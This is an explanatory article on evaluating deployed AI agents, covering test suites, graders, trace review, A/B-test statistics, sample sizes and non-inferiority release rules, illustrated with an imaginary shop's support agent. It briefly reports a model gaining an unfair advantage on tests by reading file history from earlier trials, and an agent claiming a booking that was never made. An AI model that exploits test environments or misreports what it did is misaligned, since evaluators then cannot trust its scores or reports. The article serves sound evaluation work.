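# Evaluating deployed AI agents: pre-release checks, live monitoring and online experiments

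## What it means to evaluate a deployed agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. When a customer wants to change a flight, an agent may look up the booking, check the airline's rules, compare fares and update the reservation, choosing each step based on the previous one. A deployed agent does this for real users. Evaluating it means measuring how well it does the work, both before a new version is released and for as long as that version is in use.

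Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found agents in deployment or pilot use across 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. Developers usually limited the agents' autonomy, with 68% of agents taking at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

Testing an agent is harder than testing the language model inside it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under varied driving conditions. Ordinary software testing methods only partly apply, because they assume that a program behaves the same way each time. An agent given the same request twice may take different steps and reach different results, and an early mistake can spoil every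 step after it.

### The parts of an agent and the parts of a test

The harness is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that runs them. Evaluators measure the model and harness together because users always use them together. Each version of this combination is a variant, and variants may differ in model, prompt, tools or settings. A newer model does not guarantee a better variant. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because prompts and harnesses that worked with the old model broke when the team switched to its successor.

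The vocabulary for tests has largely settled, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, sets it out clearly. A task is one test case, which specifies what the agent receives and what counts as success. A trial is one run of the agent on a task, and evaluators run several trials per task because results vary. The trace is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. A grader scores the trial and can be a piece of code, a second language model or a person. The outcome is the state of the real or simulated world when the trial ends.

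An agent's trace may not match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. If there is no reservation, a grader that checks only the final message will pass the run, while one that queries the database will fail it.

Graders also err by being too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the designers' intended solution, but the grader marked it wrong. Scores therefore contain errors, and somebody has to read traces to find out how large they are.

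An imaginary online shop uses an agent for customer support. The agent receives 1,000 conversations a day and resolves 70% of them, meaning it settles the customer's request without a human employee taking over. One task might be to handle a customer's request for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken. The outcome is whether the payment system shows a refund of the right amount to the right person. The shop's engineers have rewritten the agent's prompt and want to know whether to release the new variant.

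### Three methods, three questions

Before release, engineers can use automated testing to check whether the new variant passes the cases they already know about. They run it on stored tasks, with simulated customers and a copy of the shop's systems, and graders score the trials. This tests the variant without affecting real customers. Anthropic recommends it as the first line of defence, on each change to the agent and each upgrade of the model. Repeating full runs this often is expensive, so *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines ways to run fewer questions each time. It draws on 574 past runs of the benchmark for a single analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users.

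Live monitoring continuously measures a released agent's work with real users, including its resolution rate, errors, complaints and the time each conversation takes. It covers requests that no engineer thought to turn into a task. Unlike stored tasks, real conversations do not come with a correct outcome written down in advance, so the shop must infer success from signs such as whether the customer came back with the same complaint.

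An online experiment, or A/B test, tests whether the new variant causes better results than the old one. The shop randomly assigns customers to the old prompt (the control) or the new one (the treatment) over the same days and compares the resolution rates. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the prompt. An experiment makes sense once the variant is good enough for real customers and the agent has enough traffic for a conclusive result.

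In Anthropic's comparison the methods trade off roughly as follows.

| Method | Question | Stage | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Does this version pass known cases? | Before release, on every change | Fast, repeatable, harmless to users | Upkeep; false confidence where tasks differ from real use |
| Live monitoring | How is the live version doing? | From launch onward | Real behaviour at scale; failures that tests missed | Users meet the problem first; noisy signals; no answer key |
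| Online experiment | Does the new version cause better results than the old? | With a releasable variant and enough traffic | Actual results for users; control of outside influences | Days or weeks of waiting; only deployed changes; little indication of why a metric moved |

Anthropic's comparison also includes three practices that mostly provide input for the methods in the table. User feedback reveals problems that nobody anticipated, but few users send any, and those who do tend to report severe failures. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of traces by hand each week, which catches subtle faults that automatic checks miss. Formal studies with trained raters are slow and expensive, and are best used to check whether a model grader agrees with people.

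One evaluation method cannot replace another, even if it is cheaper or already in place. Suppose the new prompt passes every stored task about refunds and deliveries, and the shop then starts to sell gift cards. Those passes don't show whether the agent can handle a question about an expired gift card. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), tests before release catch known kinds of failure, while monitoring and A/B tests pick up new kinds and shifts in what users ask for. NIST, the US government's standards institute, similarly describes automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) as a common tool that cannot meet every evaluation objective.

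Monitoring is a poor substitute for an experiment. If the shop gives everyone the new prompt on Monday and the resolution rate climbs from 70% to 74%, the prompt may be the cause, or a courier strike may have ended that weekend, leaving fewer of the hardest complaints. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft, where Office 365 users who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy use explains both facts, since people who use the product all day run into more errors and also have more reason to stay, so adding crashes would not help Microsoft keep users.

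Experiments can't replace tests either. An experiment on an untested variant could expose real customers to faults such as refunds sent to the wrong account, and no team can wait a week or more for results on every small edit. But a variant that passes its tests still needs an experiment, because developers' confidence in an idea is weak evidence that it will work. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas teams tried on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. That figure comes from websites and ordinary software. The success rate may be higher for agents, but it would be optimistic to assume so.

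Anthropic compares combining these methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, an image from safety engineering. Each layer has holes, but the next can catch a failure that gets through. Many teams lack the first layer, a fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs. Of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025, 15 had no such set and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some teams went without one because they worked in regulated fields such as insurance, where no public data existed and experts needed months to write and label tasks. Others customised the agent so heavily for each client that no common test would fit.

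### What a resolution rate can tell

Each of these methods produces rates, and a rate from a limited number of conversations will differ somewhat from the agent's true rate. How much it differs depends first on how varied the conversations are. Score each resolved conversation 1 and each unresolved one 0. The average is then 0.7, which is simply the resolution rate, p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. Seven conversations in ten lie 0.3 above it and three in ten lie 0.7 below it, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any yes/no result the sum simplifies to

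variance = p(1 − p)

which is largest, at 0.25, when half the conversations succeed, and shrinks towards zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. For a rate p measured over n conversations, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 conversations a day and a rate of 70%, the shop's daily standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.45 percentage points. Even if the agent does not change, its daily rate will vary by a point or two around 70%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so the shop needs four days of conversations to halve it.

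A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the shop observes a rate of 70% in a day, the interval is 67.2% to 72.8%. Across many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate. The same arithmetic is also useful for checking other people's numbers. Pan and colleagues report that 74% of practitioners with deployed agents rely on human checks, based on 31 answers to that question. The 95% interval for that figure is about 59% to 90%, and it doesn't account for the researchers having recruited largely through their own professional networks.

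Comparing two variants adds a second source of error, because both rates are estimates. The variances of two independent estimates add, so with n conversations in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × variance/n). With 1,000 conversations per group and a rate near 70%, that is 2.05 percentage points.

The shop now needs a rule for when to believe a difference. The usual rule is the two-sided 5% test, which counts a result as statistically significant if the observed difference, in either direction, exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 4.0 points here. The test can still be wrong in two ways, which Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* defines as conditional probabilities. A false positive is a significant result when the variants are equally good, and the test sets its probability at 5%. A false negative is a non-significant result when a real difference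 exists. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when there is a real difference of a stated size.

A test's power depends on the size of the true difference. With 1,000 conversations per group, the shop's test has a power of only about 31% if the new prompt raises the resolution rate from 70% to 73%, so it would miss that improvement roughly two times in three. A non-significant result from such a small experiment is weak evidence that the new prompt does nothing.

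### How many conversations a comparison needs

It is more useful to do the reverse calculation and work out how small an effect an experiment of a given size can detect. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) proposed a measure for this. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that has a stated chance, usually 80%, of producing a significant result.

The minimum detectable effect follows from the 4.0-point threshold, which is 1.96 standard errors. If the new prompt's true gain were exactly 4.0 points, estimates from repeated experiments would form a bell curve centred on the threshold. Half would fall above it, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, four-fifths of the curve must lie above the threshold, which requires a true gain 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 5.7 points for the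 shop's two groups of 1,000.

The sample size comes out of the same equation. Write δ for the effect to detect, σ² for the variance and n for the number in each group:

δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n)

Squaring both sides gives δ² = 7.84 × 2σ²/n, and solving for n gives

n = 15.68 σ²/δ² ≈ 16 σ²/δ²

The sample size needed in each group is about sixteen times the variance divided by the square of the effect to be detected. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggested that statisticians in the drug industry memorise this rule for meetings without a computer. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give it as the standard formula for online experiments.

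For the support agent, σ² is 0.21. To detect a gain of 4 points, the shop needs 16 × 0.21/0.04² = 2,100 conversations in each group. A gain of 2 points takes 8,400, and a gain of 1 point takes 33,600. Halving the effect quadruples the sample because the formula squares the effect. Early in development, a change may move the resolution rate by ten points, which the shop can detect with 336 conversations per group. A mature agent improves by a point at a time, and detecting that takes 100 times as many conversations.

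The rule is an approximation, as Lehr stressed, and the 16 applies to only one choice of error rates. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases it to 21, while keeping 80% power and cutting the false-positive rate to 1% increases it to 23.5. For two different rates, Lehr uses the variance at their average. With 70% and 74%, this gives 2,016 conversations instead of 2,100, a difference too small to matter in planning. The formula also treats conversations as independent, which is a more serious limitation. Several conversations with the same customer tend to have similar outcomes, and the shop then needs more conversations in total.

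Bloom argued that a trial meant to inform a decision should use a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, because a programme that does nothing and one that does harm would both be dropped. By Bloom's multiple of 2.49 standard errors, a one-sided 5% test needs about a fifth fewer observations than a two-sided one. The argument is reasonable for a job-training scheme but fits an agent less well, because a shop that sees its resolution rate fall wants to know that the fall is real so that it can find the cause.

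Experimenters who ignore the rule can get a misleading result, which is worse than an inconclusive one. Kohavi and colleagues examine a published test of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old page and 12 of 75 visitors to the new one took the desired action. The publisher announced a 337% improvement, with a p-value of 0.009 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference). To detect even a 10% relative improvement on the old page's rate, a large gain by industry standards, the test needed 41,642 visitors per page. With around 80, its power to detect such a gain was 3%. Eighty visitors per page would be enough if the true improvement were 337%, but Kohavi and colleagues have worked with tens of thousands of A/B tests and never seen an improvement in conversions anywhere near that large, so they consider luck the likelier explanation.

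Small experiments exaggerate gains because only a large measured difference counts as significant. If the shop ran its test on 100 conversations per group, the difference would have to reach 12.7 points. A prompt with a true gain of 2 points could pass only if chance inflated that gain at least sixfold, and the shop would then report the inflated number.

Low power also raises the share of announced wins that are false. Kohavi and colleagues cite a success rate of about 10% for new ideas at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads. At that rate, 100 of 1,000 ideas help, and experiments with 80% power detect 80 of them. Of the 900 that do not help, 2.5%, or about 22, appear as significant improvements by chance. So about 22% of the apparent wins are false, far more than the 5% that many people expect from a test at the 5% significance level. If the experiments have only 20% power, the false share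 rises to 53%.

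## Automated checks before release

A release decision based on stored tasks is only as reliable as the tasks and their graders. The number of tasks matters just as much, because evaluators using a small suite cannot distinguish a slightly worse variant from one that scored lower by chance.

### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic separates test suites by purpose. A capability suite holds tasks the agent often fails, so engineers can see whether a change extends what it can do. A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks the agent should already pass, and engineers rerun it to catch declines. Its pass rate should be close to 100%. Once the agent handles a capability task reliably, engineers can move it to the regression suite.

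The online shop's regression suite would include the broken-kettle refund, which its agent has handled for months, so a failure there needs an explanation. Its capability suite might include a task in which a customer returns two of five items bought with a discount code. If the old variant also fails that task, a failure by the new one is no reason to block the release.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, such as bug reports or support tickets. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. Suites of this size catch large failures well. In one of that report's 30-case tests, which required citations, adding generic rules to the user prompt cut the number of passes from 26 to 9 for Qwen 2.5, a small open model. Stricter instructions about output format improved the same model's data extraction.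 Since an edit can help with one job and harm another, the suite has to cover every job the agent does.

The test suite also has to cover cases where the agent should not act. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If the shop wrote tasks only for customers who deserve a refund, its engineers could tune the agent until it refunded everyone, while its test scores kept rising.

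### Clean environments and reliable graders

Every trial should start from the same state. Suppose the shop runs the kettle task twice without resetting its copy of the payment system. The refund from the first trial is still there in the second, so the agent correctly declines to issue another, and the grader fails it. Leftover data can also inflate scores. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the file history from earlier trials.

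Building a test environment that resets properly can take most of the effort. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software company's account of a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, describes a startup whose agent repaired faults in server systems. The startup hoped for a shortcut, but Buleandra advised it to build a simulated cluster of servers, fill it with realistic data and faults, and make the cluster resettable to a known state.

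Anthropic advises using code graders wherever code can check the result, and grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took. Checks on the exact order of tool calls proved too rigid, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. Code graders also need checking. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks asked for results nobody could reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive harness.

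Model graders can fail without any visible sign. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models judge whether 1,200 answers were faithful to their source documents. They measured the chance that a grader would score a randomly chosen faithful answer above an unfaithful one, where 50% is guessing. For GPT-4.1 nano, the cheaper model, the chance was 60%, although its verdicts were always well formed and came with plausible explanations. For GPT-4o it was 78%, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best subject. Both models are old, and current ones probably grade better, but only a comparison with human labels can confirm that a grader works for a particular job. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 labelled cases before a validation can support release decisions.

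When a team compares two variants, a grader that makes mistakes at the same rate on both does less harm than one that favours either. A grader that scores long replies too highly, for example, would favour a new prompt that makes the agent wordy. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a test for this problem that checks whether release decisions based only on a model grader differ from those based on reference labels.

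### Why somebody has to read the traces

Buleandra once tested a newer model on a set of data-analysis tasks, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before sending the result to Anthropic's research team, Buleandra read the traces. The newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This is generally reasonable, but here it happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the nine-point gain disappeared, according to Arize.

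The mistake was in the explanation for the newer model's higher score, and the evidence of it was in the traces. No statistical test would have caught it, because the difference in scores was real. More tasks or trials would only have made that difference look more certain.

Traces can also show that a test never exercised the change it was meant to assess. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a task that passed every static check, but the agent then ran for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison because the two variants had effectively been tested under the same conditions. It is sensible to start with the traces from tasks on which the two variants got different results.

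### From results to a release rule

Test runs are often incomplete because a grader crashes or a trace is missing, so a release rule may need more outcomes than pass and fail. The release gate that Zeloni and colleagues built for a consulting firm has four: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. Certain failures, such as leaking personal data, block the release even if every other case passes. A case with no results counts as not evaluable, and a single such case sends the release to a person. Averaging only the available results would treat the missing ones as harmless.

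Jarmak recommends recording the rule before running the comparison, because otherwise a team can accept a decline in a release it likes and reject the same decline in another. The record should also specify the versions of the model, prompt, tools, harness, tasks and grader. Jarmak advises keeping the old variant working and rerunning at least some of its tasks, because a score copied from last month's report may reflect an environment that has since changed.

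A rule that blocks a release on any failure becomes unworkable as the test suite grows. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of good trials, a suite of 50 tasks with three trials each has a 78% chance of at least one false failure (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). The shop should keep the strict rule for a short list of critical tasks with dependable graders, and judge the rest by an overall score.

### One success in k trials, or k out of k

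Results for a single task also vary between trials, and there are two common ways to summarise them. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Over three independent trials,

pass^3 = 0.75³ = 42%

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ = 98%

Pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is useful to a programmer who can run a coding agent three times and keep the version that works. The shop is better served by pass^3, the probability that all three attempts succeed, because three customers with broken kettles get one attempt each and all expect their refunds.

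These formulas apply to a single task. They don't work with a suite's average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each coding agent ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. If every task had that success rate, pass^5 would be 0.5% and pass@5 would be 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%, much closer together, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

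The correct method is to estimate each task separately and then average. If a task succeeds in c of m trials, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with seven successes in ten trials has a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%, and a pass@3 of 119/120, or 99%.

A short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails one customer in ten still passes three trials out of three 73% of the time, and ten out of ten 35% of the time.

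### How noisy the scores are

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs covering three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They repeated each configuration ten times without changing anything, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that ran each variant once could easily mistake a gap of two or three points for progress. Scores vary even more on single tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent scored 0 in one run of a task and 0.679 in another, although both runs began from the same state.

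Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate variation in scores, because the computations that serve a model are not perfectly repeatable. Some agents' scores varied more than before. The change also affected average performance. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Tests at zero therefore don't measure how an agent performs for customers when it is deployed at another temperature.

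### Comparing two variants on the same tasks

Part of the noise is avoidable. If the old and new prompts are tested on different tasks, one may score higher because its tasks were easier. A paired comparison tests both prompts on the same tasks and uses the difference in score on each one. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs:

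n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The symbols have the following meanings.

- n is the number of independent tasks.
- δ is the minimum detectable effect.
- α is the false-positive rate, and z_α/2 is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% test.
- β is one minus the power, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
- ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two variants' true success rates. It is small if both variants find the same tasks hard.
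- σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each variant's result varies between trials of the same task, averaged over tasks.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per task for each variant.

The formula has the same structure as the sixteen-times rule for live experiments, but splits the variance into two parts. Running more trials per task shrinks the σ² terms, because the average of several attempts varies less than a single attempt. Only adding tasks reduces the error from ω², which depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

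Miller's example assumes that task difficulty is spread evenly, so that the true success rates range uniformly from 0 to 1. The average of p(1 − p) over that range is 1/6, which gives σ_A² and σ_B². For ω² Miller uses 1/9. (Miller attributes this to a correlation of 0.5 between the variants' success rates, but that correlation gives 1/12, and 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. The difference is too small to affect the argument.)

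Solving the formula for δ shows what a suite of a given size can detect. With 198 tasks and one trial each,

δ = 2.80 × √((1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6)/198) = 0.1327

With ten trials per task, each 1/6 becomes 1/60:

δ = 2.80 × √((1/9 + 1/60 + 1/60)/198) = 0.0757

Miller truncates these to 13.2% and 7.5%. Ten times as many trials cut the minimum detectable effect by a little less than half. Even unlimited trials would only reduce it to 6.6 points.

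The shop wants to detect smaller drops than that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop, with the same variances, it needs about 3,900 tasks with one trial each, or 1,260 tasks with ten trials each.

| Trials per task | Tasks needed | Total runs, both variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,900 | about 7,800 |
| 10 | about 1,260 | about 25,200 |
| Unlimited | about 970 | – |

For a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks always helps more than repeating existing ones. Repeats make sense when tasks take a lot of work to write but few resources to run, which is often the case for agents.

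The example probably overstates the noise between trials. A σ² of 1/6 implies a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs on 500 tasks, while Bjarnason and colleagues measured between 0.7 and 1.8. Scores on a regression suite vary even less, since its tasks nearly always pass. If every task has a 98% success rate under the old prompt and 95% under the new one, the shop needs about 585 tasks at one trial each to detect the drop. That is far fewer than 3,900, but still far more than the 20 to 50 tasks a team might start with.

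### Related tasks and small samples

Miller's formula counts independent tasks. Ten versions of the kettle refund with different customer names are not ten independent tasks, because an agent that misunderstands the refund policy will fail them all together. The remedy is to group related tasks into clusters and add their shared errors to the standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

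Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different tasks in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over every such pair in every cluster, counted in both orders. If related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. To compare two variants, the analyst replaces each task's score with the difference between the two variants' scores on that task.

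Correcting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger. The square of that ratio, 9.3, is the design effect, which is the factor by which correlated observations increase the sample size needed. The 9,622 questions therefore carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

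Repeated trials of the same task are very closely related, so ten trials on each of 50 tasks are not 500 independent results. The analyst should average the trials for each task, then compare the 50 averages.

Very small suites also need wider confidence intervals than the usual 1.96 standard errors. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, one configuration led another by 5.4 points, mostly because it led by 30 points on a single task. When Jarmak reran the five tasks three times for each configuration, the 30-point lead disappeared and the overall lead fell to 0.35 points. The remaining lead was 2.41 standard errors from zero, which would count as significant by the usual threshold. With only five tasks, however, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so the correct threshold, from Student's t distribution, is 2.78.

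The usual interval doesn't work when every trial succeeds. If the agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. Zeloni and colleagues use a beta-binomial interval, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 20 passes out of 20, this interval runs from 84% to 99.9%.

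### What 60 tasks can detect

In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) used a 60-task suite, with one run per task, to test whether an agent does better when it double-checks or resamples its answers. Sethi then worked out the limits of a suite that size.

When tasks are scored pass or fail, those on which both variants get the same result don't show which is better. The standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the discordant tasks, where one variant passes and the other fails. If the variants are equally good, each discordant task is equally likely to favor either one. With five discordant tasks, all five would favor the same variant 6.25% of the time by chance (2 × 0.5⁵), so that result is not significant at the 5% level. With six, the probability is 3.1%, so all six favoring the same variant is significant.

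A significant result therefore requires at least six discordant tasks. With 60 tasks, that means an observed difference of at least ten percentage points, which a variant with a smaller true effect can reach only by luck. Sethi calculated the power for several true effects, assuming that every change is in the same direction.

| True effect | Power with 60 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
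| 2 points | 0.1% | 400 |
| 5 points | 7.9% | 157 |
| 10 points | 56% | 78 |
| 15 points | 90% | 52 |

These figures are a best case. If one task changes in the opposite direction, the test requires eight changes in the main direction instead of six.

Sethi's agent already answered 56 of the 60 arithmetic questions correctly, so a method that only replaced wrong answers could change at most four results. Even correcting all four would not have produced a statistically significant result. A capability suite therefore needs tasks the agent fails, because improvement is hard to detect when the agent already passes almost every task.

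### Releasing unless the score drops

A team might release a new variant unless its score is significantly lower than the old one's. The fewer tasks the suite has, the more often this rule releases a worse variant. With 60 tasks, the rule has a 92% chance of releasing a variant that is truly 5 points worse and a 44% chance of releasing one that is 10 points worse.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated the rule on models whose work divides into slices, such as languages or customer groups. One simulated update gained 8 points on 31 slices and lost 2.2 points on the other, exceeding the 2-point limit. With 512 examples per slice, the rule released the update 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% when there was only a single slice. The rule was less likely to catch the loss with 32 slices because testing more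 slices requires a higher threshold for each one to avoid false alarms.

The loss in that simulation was only 0.2 points over the limit, so releasing the update would have done little damage. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a more serious case, in which the true loss is 20 points, the acceptable loss is 5 and the standard error is 10. The rule still releases the update 56% of the time.

### Requiring evidence that any loss is small

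A non-inferiority test assumes that the new variant is unacceptably worse, and the team releases the variant only if the data rule that out. The threshold for "unacceptably worse" is called the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires researchers to fix it before they see the data. The new variant passes if the whole 95% interval for its change in score lies above minus the margin. With a 3-point margin, an interval from −2 to +4 passes and one from −4 to +6 fails, although both are centred on +1.

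In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 32 slices, a non-inferiority rule released the harmful update 2.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the other rule. The non-inferiority rule released the update with the 20-point loss less than 0.1% of the time.

The shop can compare the rules on its own suite. Suppose it runs ten trials per task, has the variances from Miller's example, and sets a margin of 3 points. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. The table shows how often the shop would release the new prompt under each rule.

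| Tasks | True change | Release unless significantly worse | Release only if non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 97.5% | 20% |
| 200 | 3 points worse | 80% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 5 points worse | 54% | 0.3% |
| 1,260 | none | 97.5% | 80% |
| 1,260 | 3 points worse | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1,260 | 5 points worse | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

With 1,260 tasks, both rules work fairly well. With 200 tasks, the rule that looks for a significant drop releases most bad prompts, and the non-inferiority rule blocks most harmless ones. The non-inferiority rule cannot make up for missing data, but under it a small suite causes problems for the team rather than for customers.

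A pre-release check with too few test examples can block even updates that improve the model. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify updates with a 3-point margin, using 35 to 37 test examples per digit. Every attempt failed, including those for updates that were on average slightly more accurate than the model they would have replaced. The test was unusually demanding because it made few assumptions, but no method could have shown much with so few examples.

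The shop would do better to work out how many extra failed conversations it could accept, and then check whether its suite is large enough to test for that, than to widen the margin until a new version can pass. *Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a controller for biomedical research agents, sets its margin at 1.25 times the standard deviation between five runs of the old version, and gives no verdict on a benchmark where the old version ran only once. Withholding a verdict there is sound, because one run is not enough to measure how much scores vary. But a margin based on noise allows larger losses on noisier benchmarks, even though those losses would harm customers just as much.

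Sending doubtful cases to a person is a compromise between the two rules. The gate that Zeloni and colleagues built estimates the probability that a new version is more than 3 points worse than the old one. It blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%, and sends it to manual review if the probability is lower but still above a threshold, which is 50% by default and 40% in a stricter setting. In simulations on suites of 20 to 200 cases, the stricter setting promoted 22% to 35% of versions that were truly 5 points worse, while a simple rule that promoted any version scoring no more than 3 points below the old one let through 29% to 42%. The stricter setting also held back 24% to 49% of versions that had not changed. The default setting was roughly as lenient as the simple rule, and even the stricter one falls far short of requiring evidence that the loss is small.

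A good rule can still let a harmful update through if a team tries many prompts on the same tasks and releases whichever passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 updates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates reduced that to 3%. The shop could instead tune its prompts on one set of tasks and keep a separate set for a single final test.

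Comparing each release only with the one before it can let small losses add up. With a margin of 3 points, a release can have a real loss of nearly 3 points and still pass, so five such releases in a row could leave the agent almost 15 points worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed earlier version, or limiting the total loss across all future releases.

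## How well pre-release scores predict live performance

A test suite's predictive validity is how closely its scores agree with live results. Evaluators measure it by taking agent variants that have both an offline score and results from real users, and checking whether the variants that scored higher offline also did better with users.

Adding tasks makes a score more precise but not necessarily more valid, because the tasks may not represent the agent's live work. Suppose the online shop writes 4,000 refund tasks and finds that the new prompt beats the old one by 3 points, with a small margin of error. If most live conversations concern late deliveries, the shop still doesn't know whether its resolution rate will rise.

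Noisy scores can make a suite look less predictive of live performance than it is. Suppose the shop has compared many new prompts with their predecessors, and the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points on the suite and 2 points in live use. A 200-task suite measures each gain with a standard error of 2.7 points, and an experiment with 1,000 conversations per group has a standard error of 2.05 points. Real differences then account for only 55% of the variance in suite results (3²/(3² + 2.7²)) and 49% of the variance in live results. Even if the true gains were perfectly correlated, the shop would expect to see a correlation of only √(0.55 × 0.49) = 0.52, rather than 1.

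The check also needs many variants, even if each one ran many tasks. With ten variants, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95.

### Why scores and live results disagree

Pre-release test tasks often do not resemble the work agents do once deployed. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that public benchmark scores often correlate only loosely with a model's usefulness to developers. SWE-bench, a public family of software-repair tasks, consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and its task descriptions are far longer than the requests developers type. An agent that follows a detailed specification well may be poor at working out what a one-line complaint means. Hand-written safety tests have a similar weakness. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*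 that such prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

Tasks also become less useful over time, because users start asking for different things and tasks that once distinguished good agents from bad ones become so easy that every agent passes. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, but the gap was wider on more varied tasks. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, the maintainers removed tasks that had become too easy, repaired faulty ones and adjusted the time and memory limits.

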